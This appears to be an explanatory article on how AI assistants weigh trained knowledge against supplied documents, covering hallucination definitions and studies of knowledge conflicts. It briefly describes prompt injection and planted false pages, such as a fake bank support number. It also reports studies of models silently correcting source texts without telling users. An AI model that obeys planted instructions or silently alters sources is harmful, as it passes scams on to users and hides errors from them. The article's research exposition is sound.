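# How AI assistants combine trained knowledge with supplied text, and why they make unsupported statements

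## The two sources of an answer and the ways it can fail

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Their answers draw on two sources, trained knowledge and supplied text. Trained knowledge is whatever the model can state using only its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Supplied text is everything that arrives with the request, including documents, search results, the output of software tools and earlier turns of the conversation. Research papers use other names for these sources. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) call trained knowledge "parametric knowledge" (the weights are the model's parameters) or "memory", and supplied text "context".

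Either source can be wrong, be out of date or lack the needed information, and the answer may read as smoothly as it would if the source were sound. People who build or evaluate assistants therefore need to know what supports a statement as well as whether it is true.

### How facts get into the weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. (It first computes a raw score for each token, the logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities.) After "The capital of Australia is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Canberra" and a little on "Sydney". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 such rounds. What the model computes each time is

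P(next token | text so far; weights)

and the two sources of an answer are the two things to the right of the bar. Training changes the weights. A request changes only the text so far.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers feed the model a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position, they compare the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjust all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product, without anyone entering them, because it cannot reliably predict "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" unless something in its weights connects the city with Australia and with being a capital. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes pretraining as learning about language and the world by predicting words. Developers cannot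 look up a fact in the weights and see which page it came from. Post-training, the later stage that turns the raw predictor into a helpful assistant, adds comparatively little factual knowledge.

How reliably a model recalls a fact depends on how often the training text repeats it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) links a model's accuracy on a question to the number of pretraining documents that mention both the subject and the answer. Each mention changes the model's weights slightly, and one mention among trillions of tokens may not change them enough for the model to recall the fact.

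Some rare facts also can't be predicted from anything else in the data. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can spell a word it has seldom seen, but no pattern gives a stranger's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound for such facts: after pretraining, the rate of false answers should be at least the share of the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Naturalists estimate undiscovered species in a similar way, since many species seen only once in a sample suggest that the sample missed many more. For a birthday missing from the training text, the model has learned that the answer is a date but not which date. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the language it learned from. A model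 can escape the bound by answering "I don't know", but in practice models often guess when unsure.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page for one of the company's models, lists both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". Both are June 2026 for that model, but they can differ because people keep writing about an event for years. The training data therefore has little about the last months before the cutoff, which makes recent events rare facts even when the data includes them. When something changes after the cutoff, the weights still hold the old fact, with no sign that it is out of date.

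### What supplied text does

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, including the instructions, the question, any documents and the answer so far. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for its current models, enough for several long novels.

Text in the context window changes the answer by changing the probabilities of the next token. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model asked who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its trained knowledge favours Andy Jassy, who once held the post. If the question is preceded by a sentence stating that Matt Garman became chief executive in June 2024, "Matt" becomes a much likelier next token. The weights do not change, so when the model is asked again in a new conversation without that sentence, it favours Jassy again.

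Supplied text does not switch off trained knowledge. The model needs its weights to read the sentence, and those weights still make "Jassy" a somewhat more likely answer. Models sometimes ignore supplied text altogether.

Someone still has to choose which text to supply. A user with a question about one contract can paste in the contract, but a company with a million documents needs software to find the right page. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual method: a system fetches passages that bear on the question and puts them in the supplied text before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it under that name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used one neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the passage is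 about. Another network turned the question into a vector of the same kind. A search then found the five or ten passages whose vectors best matched the question's, and a language model wrote the answer from the question and the passages together. Their system combined the passages by weighting:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The sum weights each retrieved passage by how closely it matches the question, so closer matches have more influence on the answer. In a variant, the system repeats the weighting at every token, so one sentence can draw on several passages. Many current systems drop the weighting and paste the best passages into one prompt.

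Lewis and colleagues compared their system with "closed-book" models, which get only the question. A closed-book question is therefore one that a model must answer from trained knowledge alone. RAG is attractive because its operator can replace the document collection when the world changes, without retraining the model. But the old facts stay in the weights, so Xu and colleagues regard conflicts between the weights and retrieved passages as inevitable.

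The two sources can also mix within a few words, and the finished text doesn't show which words came from which source. When the 2020 system wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, the passage containing the title strongly influenced the word "Sun". After that word, no passage had much more influence than the others, which suggests that the model finished the title from its weights.

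### Grounded and accurate

A statement is grounded if it is in the supplied text or follows from it. It is accurate if it is true in the world. These are different properties, though people tend to confuse them.

An online shop gives its assistant the shop's refund policy. The policy allows returns within 30 days and lists a warehouse address for them. The warehouse has since moved, and nobody has updated the address. The policy does not include how long a card refund takes. It also does not mention any fee, and the shop charges none. A customer asks how to return a kettle.

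| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "You have 30 days to return it." The policy states this and the shop honours it. | "Send it to the warehouse in Mill Lane." The policy gives this address, but the warehouse has moved. |
| **Not grounded** | "The refund may take a few working days to reach your card." True of card refunds generally, but absent from the policy. | "We deduct a 10% restocking fee." The fee appears nowhere in the policy and does not exist. |

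The two inaccurate statements need different fixes. The shop has to correct the address in its policy document. Changing the model wouldn't help, and a checker that compares the answer with the policy will miss this mistake every time, because the two match. The same checker catches the fee, but it also flags the remark about working days, which only helped the customer.

The table classifies statements, and a single answer can contain several. In "You have 30 days, less a 10% restocking fee," the 30 days is correct and the fee is invented.

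It also leaves out how the model arrived at a statement. The remark about working days is common knowledge that a model has seen thousands of times. If the model had guessed an obscure detail of the shop's business and happened to be right, the guess would sit in the same cell as that remark. An unsupported statement is one asserted as fact that neither the supplied text nor well-learned knowledge backs. The lucky guess and the fee are both unsupported, but the old address is not, because the policy backs it.

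### What researchers mean by "hallucination"

Researchers use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source, which the table calls grounded, and "factuality" for agreement with the world, which the table calls accurate. "Hallucination" is harder to place because its meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence the system was translating.

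Summarization researchers kept the source document as the standard for judging a summary. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) say in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document. This definition covers the whole bottom row of the table, including the true remark about working days. They call such true additions "factual hallucinations" and argue that these are acceptable if they improve the summary, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this.

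They also split the row into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside it. "You have 60 days" would be intrinsic, and the restocking fee would be extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination can even be true. If the policy gave the warehouse's old address and the assistant gave the new one, the answer would contradict the policy but be correct.

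Once people began asking models questions without attaching a document, "hallucination" increasingly came to refer to factual errors. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the word for both departures from the input ("faithfulness hallucination") and departures from the facts ("factuality hallucination"). Kalai and colleagues use it to mean plausible falsehoods.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this drift. They judge hallucination against the model's input and training data, and use "factuality" for whether an answer is true in the world. Suppose a model with a cutoff of September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held and answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had since hosted them, but it matches the training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. They separate the two problems because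 the remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents invention but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieval can supply the missing fact. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues rely on assumptions that it includes Wikipedia and does not include things they made up. They also redefine "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, so the word now has two senses in the literature.

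The definitions sort the shop's four statements differently:

| Statement | Lacks support in the document | Plausible falsehood | Inconsistent with input or training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days to return | No | No | No |
| A few working days | Yes | No | No, if the training data contained it |
| Old warehouse address | No | Yes | No |
| Restocking fee | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the invented fee counts as a hallucination in all three columns. A claim that a product "halves hallucinations" means little unless its maker says which column the claim refers to.

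Liu and colleagues propose to settle the matter by requiring evaluators to specify a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources disagree. An answer then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. In their opening example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. Someone testing summaries would mark this reply wrong, while someone testing general knowledge would mark it right. The scheme is useful because it makes that disagreement explicit, but it does not count a claim as a hallucination if the reference world leaves its truth unknown. If the reference is the refund policy alone, the assistant's claim about the restocking fee is merely unknown and so is not counted. To catch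 it, the evaluator has to include the shop's real charges in the reference or count missing support as a separate kind of failure.

### Three kinds of conflict

So far, the policy and the model's trained knowledge have mostly provided different information. They can also contradict each other, and Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contradiction.

A context-memory conflict, or more plainly a source conflict, occurs when the supplied text contradicts the answer the model would give from its weights alone, as with Garman and Jassy. The same document can therefore cause a conflict for one model but not for another with a later training cutoff.

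Inter-context conflict is a clash within the supplied text. A search might return both this year's refund policy and last year's, or a correct article alongside a fabricated one. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the category to agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks over many steps and often store notes and procedures. Product makers call such notes "memory", but the model receives the notes as text in its window, so a clash between a note and a procedure is an inter-context conflict and doesn't involve the weights.

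Intra-memory conflict is a conflict within a model's weights, and it appears when the model gives different answers to the same question worded differently. For example, training text gathered over many years names several heads of AWS, each correct at the time of writing. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts, which have one answer, from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. Besides contradictory training text, Xu and colleagues attribute the conflict to randomness in how software picks tokens and to attempts to edit single facts in the weights, which can leave related facts inconsistent.

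They name two main causes of source conflict. The world may have changed since training, in which case the supplied text is right and the model's trained knowledge is out of date, or the text may contain misinformation, in which case the trained knowledge may well be right. A rule that always favours the same source will therefore get one of these cases wrong.

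## Deciding which source should govern the answer

The designer of an assistant has to decide in advance which source it should follow when the supplied text and the model's trained knowledge disagree. It is better to base this decision on what the user is asking for, because always following the same source does not work for every request.

### Where the two simple rules fail

Always trusting the document works only if the document is right. Suppose a search for the current head of AWS returns a 2020 article naming Andy Jassy. Without the article, a model trained on recent data would have answered "Matt Garman", so trusting it makes the answer worse.

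False text can do more damage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, include a test passage that recommends treating a toothache by polishing off the decay with sandpaper and putting a few drops of motor oil on the tooth. When they asked a model whether people can treat a toothache at home, it repeated the passage's advice, including the motor oil.

People also plant text to manipulate assistants. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that an assistant will carry them out. Sun and colleagues warn that making a model follow supplied text blindly could increase this risk. Planted text can also be false information. For example, a scammer can put up a page with a fake support number for a bank, and an assistant that trusts every document will pass the number on.

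The rule "always trust the model's knowledge" avoids these problems, but it makes retrieval useless and fails on private data and anything that happened after the knowledge cutoff. For example, a model has never seen a particular employee's contract but has learned what such contracts usually contain. If the usual notice period is one month and this contract specifies three, an assistant following the rule would answer "one month", which is wrong but plausible.

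### Four kinds of request

Suppose a museum leaflet reads, "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1988. The museum acquired its section of the Wall in March 1990." The first date is a year too early. The second is correct and appears in no other document. How an assistant should treat the wrong date depends on the request.

| Kind of request | Example | Source that should govern | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
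| Reporting | "What date does the leaflet give for the fall of the Wall?" | The leaflet | "9 November 1988. This looks like a mistake, since the Wall fell in 1989." |
| General knowledge | "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" | Trained knowledge | "9 November 1989. The leaflet has 1988, which is wrong." |
| Combining | "How long after the fall of the Wall did the museum get its section?" | The leaflet for the museum, trained knowledge for the Wall | "About four months. I used 1989 for the fall of the Wall, not the leaflet's 1988." |
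| Transforming | "Translate the leaflet into Spanish." | The leaflet | A translation that keeps 1988, then a separate note about the year |

A reporting request is about what the document says, so the correct answer is "1988", not "1989". The user may be a proofreader looking for errors, or a lawyer whose case depends on the date written in a letter. Pointing out the mistake is still useful if the assistant first reports what the document says.

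When a user asks a general-knowledge question, the leaflet is only one piece of evidence, and the assistant should use whichever source is more likely to be right. For well-known facts that don't change, this is usually the model's trained knowledge. The training text mentions the fall of the Wall many times, so trained knowledge is more reliable here than a single leaflet. For an obscure fact, or one that may have changed since the cutoff, a recent document from a reputable publisher is often better evidence. The answer should still mention the date the leaflet gives, since the user may be about to rely on the leaflet for something else.

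Combining the sources is harder because the designer can't pick one for the whole answer. Only the leaflet has the museum's acquisition date, but trained knowledge is more reliable for the Wall's date. If the model took both dates from the leaflet, it would answer "sixteen months". The arithmetic would be correct and a reader would have no way to spot the error, so the model should state which date it used for the Wall.

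Translating, correcting spelling and reformatting require knowledge of language but no facts about Berlin. If the assistant changed the year, the Spanish leaflet would no longer match the German or English one, and the museum might not find out until a visitor complained. The note about the error belongs outside the translation, because the user may paste the translated text into a layout. If another program reads the output, the note should go in a separate field.

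Users rarely say which kind of request they are making. If someone uploads the leaflet and then asks "When did the Wall fall?", the question could be about history or about the leaflet. An answer that gives both dates and labels each one covers both readings and is only a few words longer. Some requests combine two kinds, such as "Summarize this report and tell me whether its figures are plausible." The summary should keep the report's figures, while the assessment should draw on all of the model's trained knowledge as well.

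### How conflict affects different tasks

Even when a designer chooses the right source for a request, the model may not keep to it. Sun and colleagues tested this by putting the same conflicts into different tasks. They started from questions with at least two documented answers and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other.

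For each remaining question, they prepared three passages: one that agreed with the model's own answer, one that contradicted it plausibly, and one that contradicted it implausibly. In their example, a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. The plausible contradiction attributes them to the gravity of Mars, and the implausible one to a dance party. The plausible passages came from existing datasets, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the implausible ones.

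The researchers then set five tasks. In the first, the model copied the sentence that answered the question, which requires no knowledge of the subject. In the others, it chose from four options. The second task was to answer only from the passage, the third was to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, the fourth was to combine the two, and the fifth was to answer from two passages that disagreed, as can happen in a RAG system. In the last two tasks, the correct response to a contradiction was to select both answers.

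They tested five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The results for one of the open models, Qwen2.5-7B, show the pattern:

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer only from the passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
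| Ignore the passage | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Combine passage and knowledge | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Answer from two passages | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

The figures for answering only from the passage and for ignoring it are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which give partial credit based on both how much of the correct answer the model gave and how much of its answer was correct.

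Conflict between the passage and trained knowledge hardly affected copying, but it badly affected the two tasks in which the prompt named a single source. Models still drew on their trained knowledge when told to use only the passage, and still drew on the passage when told to ignore it. The same model can therefore rely too much on trained knowledge in one task and too much on the passage in another.

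GPT-5.2 had this problem too. When it had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its trained knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. When it had to ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one.

The scores for the last two tasks look better than they are, because a model that selects only one of two correct options still gets an F1 of about 67. Scores in the 60s are therefore what one would expect from a model that usually gives one side. With plausible contradictions, Qwen2.5-7B selected exactly the two correct options in 0.5% of the combining questions and 1.3% of the two-passage questions. The combining prompt included a warning that the source might be unreliable, so choosing one side was partly excusable there. But the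 two-passage prompt included an explicit instruction to reflect all the passages, including any contradictions. A designer who wants the assistant to disclose disagreements shouldn't assume it will do so unprompted.

A change that helps with one kind of request can hurt another. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right, another open model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on answering only from the passage but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on ignoring it. Repeating the passage several times without an explanation also made models rely on it more, but did less harm when they were supposed to ignore it.

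These are multiple-choice tests with artificial passages, and not every result is stable. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B was much worse at answering from the passage when the passage contradicted its trained knowledge (28.5%) than when the two agreed (65.3%). In a follow-up that varied how forcefully the prompt was worded, the same model did better on plausible contradictions than on agreeing passages. The broad pattern is based on all six models, but the exact numbers for any one model are less reliable.

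The same choice of source arises when a developer uses a model to grade answers. Comparing an answer with a reference answer is a reporting task, so the reference should govern even if it is wrong. In the toothache example, the reference answer to whether people can treat a toothache at home was "Yes". Despite instructions not to fact-check, GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the advice about sandpaper and motor oil was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.90.

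### Models that correct a text they should have kept

Some corrections are hard to notice because the result is true. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fix errors in a source without mentioning it. In one example, a student writes that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period. If a teacher asks for a summary of the essay and the model describes a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, the teacher will not find out that the student was wrong.

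To measure this, they took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names and other specific terms with wrong ones, which they chose in two ways. One method turned each term into a vector, added random noise and substituted the word whose vector was closest to the result, so that "Einstein" might become "Bohr". The other used a language model to choose a believable replacement of the same type. Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then worked on the altered texts, and a program checked whether their output contained the wrong term, the original, both or neither.

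In its summaries, GPT-4o put the original term back in place of the wrong one in 5.4% of cases with the noise method's replacements and 2.1% with the language model's. These rates are low mainly because a summary leaves out most of the terms in a text. Among the terms that did appear in some form, GPT-4o restored the original without saying so for about a third of the noise method's replacements and a tenth of the language model's. The noise method may produce words that fit the sentence badly and look like slips, which would make them easier to correct.

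GPT-4o restored terms more often when they were central to a text's theme. When the researchers used noise to alter only those terms, it restored 20.5% of them in its summaries. It also restored 10.5% of the noise-altered terms when rephrasing, a transforming task that should need no outside facts. The program looked only for the original and altered terms, so the study can't show whether a restored term came from the model's weights or from a clue elsewhere in the text.

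Larger models generally made more of these corrections. With the noise method, GPT-4o restored terms in summaries about twice as often as the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama did so about two and a half times as often as its 1-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge are more likely to use it. But size isn't the only factor, because o4-mini, a compact model that reasons before it answers, had the highest rate in summaries, at 7.7%.

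Models override procedures as well as names. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) made two odd versions of each of four business processes, including the handling of a sales order and of a complaint. The reversed version ran the steps backwards, so in the sales process the company confirmed the order first and received the customer's first inquiry last. The shuffled version kept the shape of the flow chart but moved the labels to different steps.

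Ten models received these versions as written descriptions or as event logs, which list the steps of past cases in order. They had to turn each one into a formal process model, essentially a precise flow chart. The researchers then compared each result's behavior with that of the odd version and the standard process, and counted an override if the standard process was the closest match.

| Input | Overrides with the ordinary prompt | Overrides with a prompt to disregard background knowledge |
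|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 27 of 80 | 13 of 80 |
| Event logs | 20 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

A log is harder to misread than a description, and the models overrode it less often. But with the ordinary prompt, five of the ten models still turned the reversed sales-order log into a process that matched the standard one perfectly on the researchers' measure.

Being good at modelling standard descriptions did little to help a model follow altered ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the ten on standard descriptions, with an average similarity of 0.80 to the correct process, where 1 is a perfect match. Its average fell to 0.33 for reversed descriptions and 0.11 for shuffled ones. Kourani and colleagues found no direct relationship between a model's size and how closely it followed the altered descriptions.

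An analyst who asks for a process model of a log that runs backwards needs to see the reversal, because it may be the fault the analyst is looking for. One could defend the language models on the grounds that a person would rightly suspect a sorting error in such a log. The study compared only the finished process models, so it doesn't show whether the language models would have pointed out the reversal if given a place to do so.

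Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI has since retired several of them from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The rates may differ for current models, though the GPT-5.2 results suggest that the problem persisted after that generation.

### The rules that developers publish

Companies that train models also publish rules for how the models should behave, and those rules apply to anything built on them. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it describes as a statement of intended behaviour. Much of the Spec concerns whose instructions the model should follow. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users, and that each instruction has an authority level that decides which one prevails in a conflict.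 In September 2025, OpenAI revised the order to Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, and no one can override the Root rules in a conversation.

This order gives an assistant's operator considerable control over which sources the assistant uses. If the museum instructs its assistant to answer only from the leaflet, a visitor can't lift the restriction by asking it to use everything it knows. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells models to obey developers and users except in specific categories, where they should refuse or give only a safe answer.

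Documents and tool outputs have much less authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, from 2024, quotes a rule that quoted text, attached files and tool outputs are untrusted by default. The model must treat any instructions inside them as information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the next major version ranked "untrusted text" last in authority, below guidelines. In October 2025, OpenAI began allowing models to treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program presumably wants it to follow the steps in the program's manual.

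These rules cover commands, so they help against hidden instructions. They help much less against the fake support number, because a model that treats a page as information still has to decide whether that information is true.

OpenAI lists several ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, including trying to avoid factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty, and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. The August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A visitor who has read the leaflet and asks "Why did the Wall fall in 1988?" is relying on a false premise.

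*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring how well models conform to their developers' specifications, reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles and has described its focus as making them "helpful, honest, and harmless". Honesty rules out changing the leaflet's date without telling the user, but it doesn't settle whether the answer should be 1988 or 1989. An honest assistant can give either date if it makes clear whether it is reporting the leaflet's date or the historical one, so the designer still has to decide which the user needs.

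## Predicting which source a model will follow when they conflict

Two experiments seem to disagree about how often a model will follow the source its designer has chosen. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models often kept their trained answer when a passage contradicted it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models nearly always switched to the passage's answer if the passage was fluent and nothing else in the prompt contradicted it.

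### Why the two experiments disagree

Longpre and colleagues started with passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of that answer with another name. In one passage, "The United States declared war on Germany" became "The United States declared war on Taiwan". When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

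memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

A ratio of 0% means that every counted answer matched the passage, and 100% means that every counted answer matched what the model had learned. Answers that matched neither are not counted.

Their main model was T5, which they trained further on a set of questions and answers. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from that set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in it, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. Much of the model's apparent tendency to keep its trained answers therefore involved answers from this recent training. On questions whose answers appeared in the set, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

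A search program supplied the passages used in training, and some did not contain the answer. The less relevant these passages were, the more often the finished model ignored a passage that contradicted its training, presumably because using them had helped it little during training. Developers can train this tendency away. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, with the substituted name as the correct answer, the ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

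Xie and colleagues suspected that swapping names made the passages too easy to reject. A passage that calls London the capital of the US but still mentions the Washington Monument contains a strong clue to the original answer. They built more coherent passages in four steps:

1. They asked a model a closed-book question, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and had it write a passage supporting its answer ("Demis Hassabis").
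2. They picked a contradicting answer ("Jeff Dean") and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting that one from scratch.
3. They used another model to check that each passage really supported its answer.
4. They showed the first model its own passage and kept the question only if it gave the same answer again.

Xie and colleagues tested eight models on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, and on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. Each model chose between its own answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain". When the models saw only two contradicting passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4, and no model exceeded 15.8%. Ratios on StrategyQA were also mostly low, although one small model, Vicuna-7B, reached 44.9%.

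The researchers also tested the same models with swapped names, and the models kept their trained answers much more often. Since everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that passage quality explains much of the disagreement. It doesn't explain all of it, because T5 had been trained on many of the answers it kept.

Some of the contradicting passages were true, because when a model's own answer to a PopQA question was wrong, the passage gave the correct one. About half of ChatGPT's closed-book answers were wrong, so many of its switches to the passage's answer may have been corrections. The 3.7% ratio shows that ChatGPT was easy to persuade, but it doesn't mean ChatGPT would accept a falsehood 96% of the time.

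### Three situations a model can be in

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) proposes, as a broader explanation, that researchers have compared results from different situations as if they were the same. If a model sees only a document and a question, the quality of the document matters most. If the model's own answer is also in the conversation, how well it learned the fact matters most. If the prompt names the source to use, that instruction outweighs both.

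To test this, he asked five models 450 PopQA questions. Each model first answered closed-book, then answered again with a false sentence before the question. One such sentence named John Farrow, who died decades before the series began, as the director of *Breaking Bad*. For the tests with explicit instructions, he used 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model gave the false answer.

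| What the model received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false sentence and the question | 99.1 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 84.7 |
| The same, after a reminder of its earlier answer in the same message | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 80.2 | 70.0 |
| The same, with its earlier answer as a previous turn of the conversation | 85.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 72.5 |
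| An instruction to use its own knowledge | 7.6 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 70.8 | 50.6 |
| An instruction to use only the document | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Instructions had by far the largest effect. By default, Gemini gave up its earlier answer almost every time, but it usually resisted the document when the prompt told it to. Instructions are therefore worth testing separately, because the default result alone might suggest that Gemini can't resist a document.

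Some of these differences are hard to interpret because the prompts varied in more than one way. When the earlier answer was a previous turn, the next message began "New source disagrees", which alerts the model to the conflict. Claude's drop from 99.1% to 85.1% could therefore come from the earlier answer, the alert or both. The reminder within a single message had no such alert, and it hardly affected GPT-5.5. Similarly, the instruction for the model to use its own knowledge came with a warning that the document might contain errors.

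The two rows for instructions also leave out answers that matched neither source, but these can be counted using a breakdown of the same results by popularity. Out of all 100 questions, Claude and GPT-5.5 each gave the false answer 5 times, Gemini 6 times, Llama 41 times and DeepSeek 63 times. About a third of Claude's answers and half of Gemini's matched neither source, so a model that does not follow the document will not necessarily give its trained answer.

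Instructions may also work less well when the document is longer. Sun and colleagues used longer passages than Jeripity Venkata's single sentences, and GPT-5.2 usually failed to ignore plausible contradictions in them. The two studies also used different prompts and scoring, but a designer shouldn't count on a rate near 6% for a real document.

His account of earlier research is less reliable than his own data. He reports that Longpre and colleagues found models ignoring the document about 47% of the time across seven models, but they give no such average. Their paper does include the figure 47.5%, but for something else: in a sample of 40 answers that matched neither the original nor the substituted name, 47.5% were invented. The 96% he attributes to Xie and colleagues roughly fits ChatGPT on PopQA but not all eight models. He also contrasts Xie and colleagues with a 2024 paper by Augenstein,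 but the reference number he gives for it belongs to Xie and colleagues' own paper, so the supposed contradiction is between two results of one study.

These mistakes don't invalidate the explanation, because Xie and colleagues' comparison supports the claim about document quality. Jeripity Venkata did not vary document quality himself.

### How well the model knows the fact

The 450 questions fell into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. With the false sentence alone, popularity made little difference to four of the five models. It mattered much more when the earlier answer appeared as a previous turn. Claude then switched to the false answer in 95.3% of cases for the least popular subjects and 71.7% for the most popular. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini's barely changed, from 96.0% to 94.5%.

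A regression expresses the same pattern as a formula. For Claude it is

ln(odds of following the document) = constant − 0.391 × ln(monthly page views + 1)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 85% means odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. If one subject has ten times the page views of another, the natural logarithm of its views is about 2.303 higher. This difference multiplies the odds by e^(−0.391 × 2.303), or about 0.41. The new odds are about 2.3, which is a probability of 2.3/3.3, or about 70%.

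Another tenfold rise would bring it down to about 48%. The coefficient's 95% confidence interval puts the probability after the first tenfold rise between 63% and 76%. The size of the drop also depends on the starting probability. At 99%, roughly where Claude was with the document alone, even the full effect would lower the probability only to about 98%.

Popularity is only a proxy for whether the model has learned the fact. Without supplied text, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of their "trained answers" were wrong and some were probably guesses. When Llama was reminded of its earlier answer, it switched in 83.0% of cases if that answer had been wrong and 56.6% if it had been right. The regression doesn't control for whether the earlier answer was correct.

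*ClashEval* (2024) found a similar asymmetry in older models. GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed the document about 90% of the time when only the document was right. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still followed the document in 60.8% of cases, but Claude Opus in 31.3%. Models tend to be more confident in answers they have learned well, so these results fit the idea that models are more likely to keep a trained answer when they are confident in it. Some of the wrong documents may also have been implausible, which would also make models less likely to follow them.

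In a larger study, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) showed that the link between popularity and resistance is not universal. They tested 31 open-weight models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3). Their basic prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They repeated this for 218 countries with many wrong capitals, and estimated how often each country's name appears in ordinary text.

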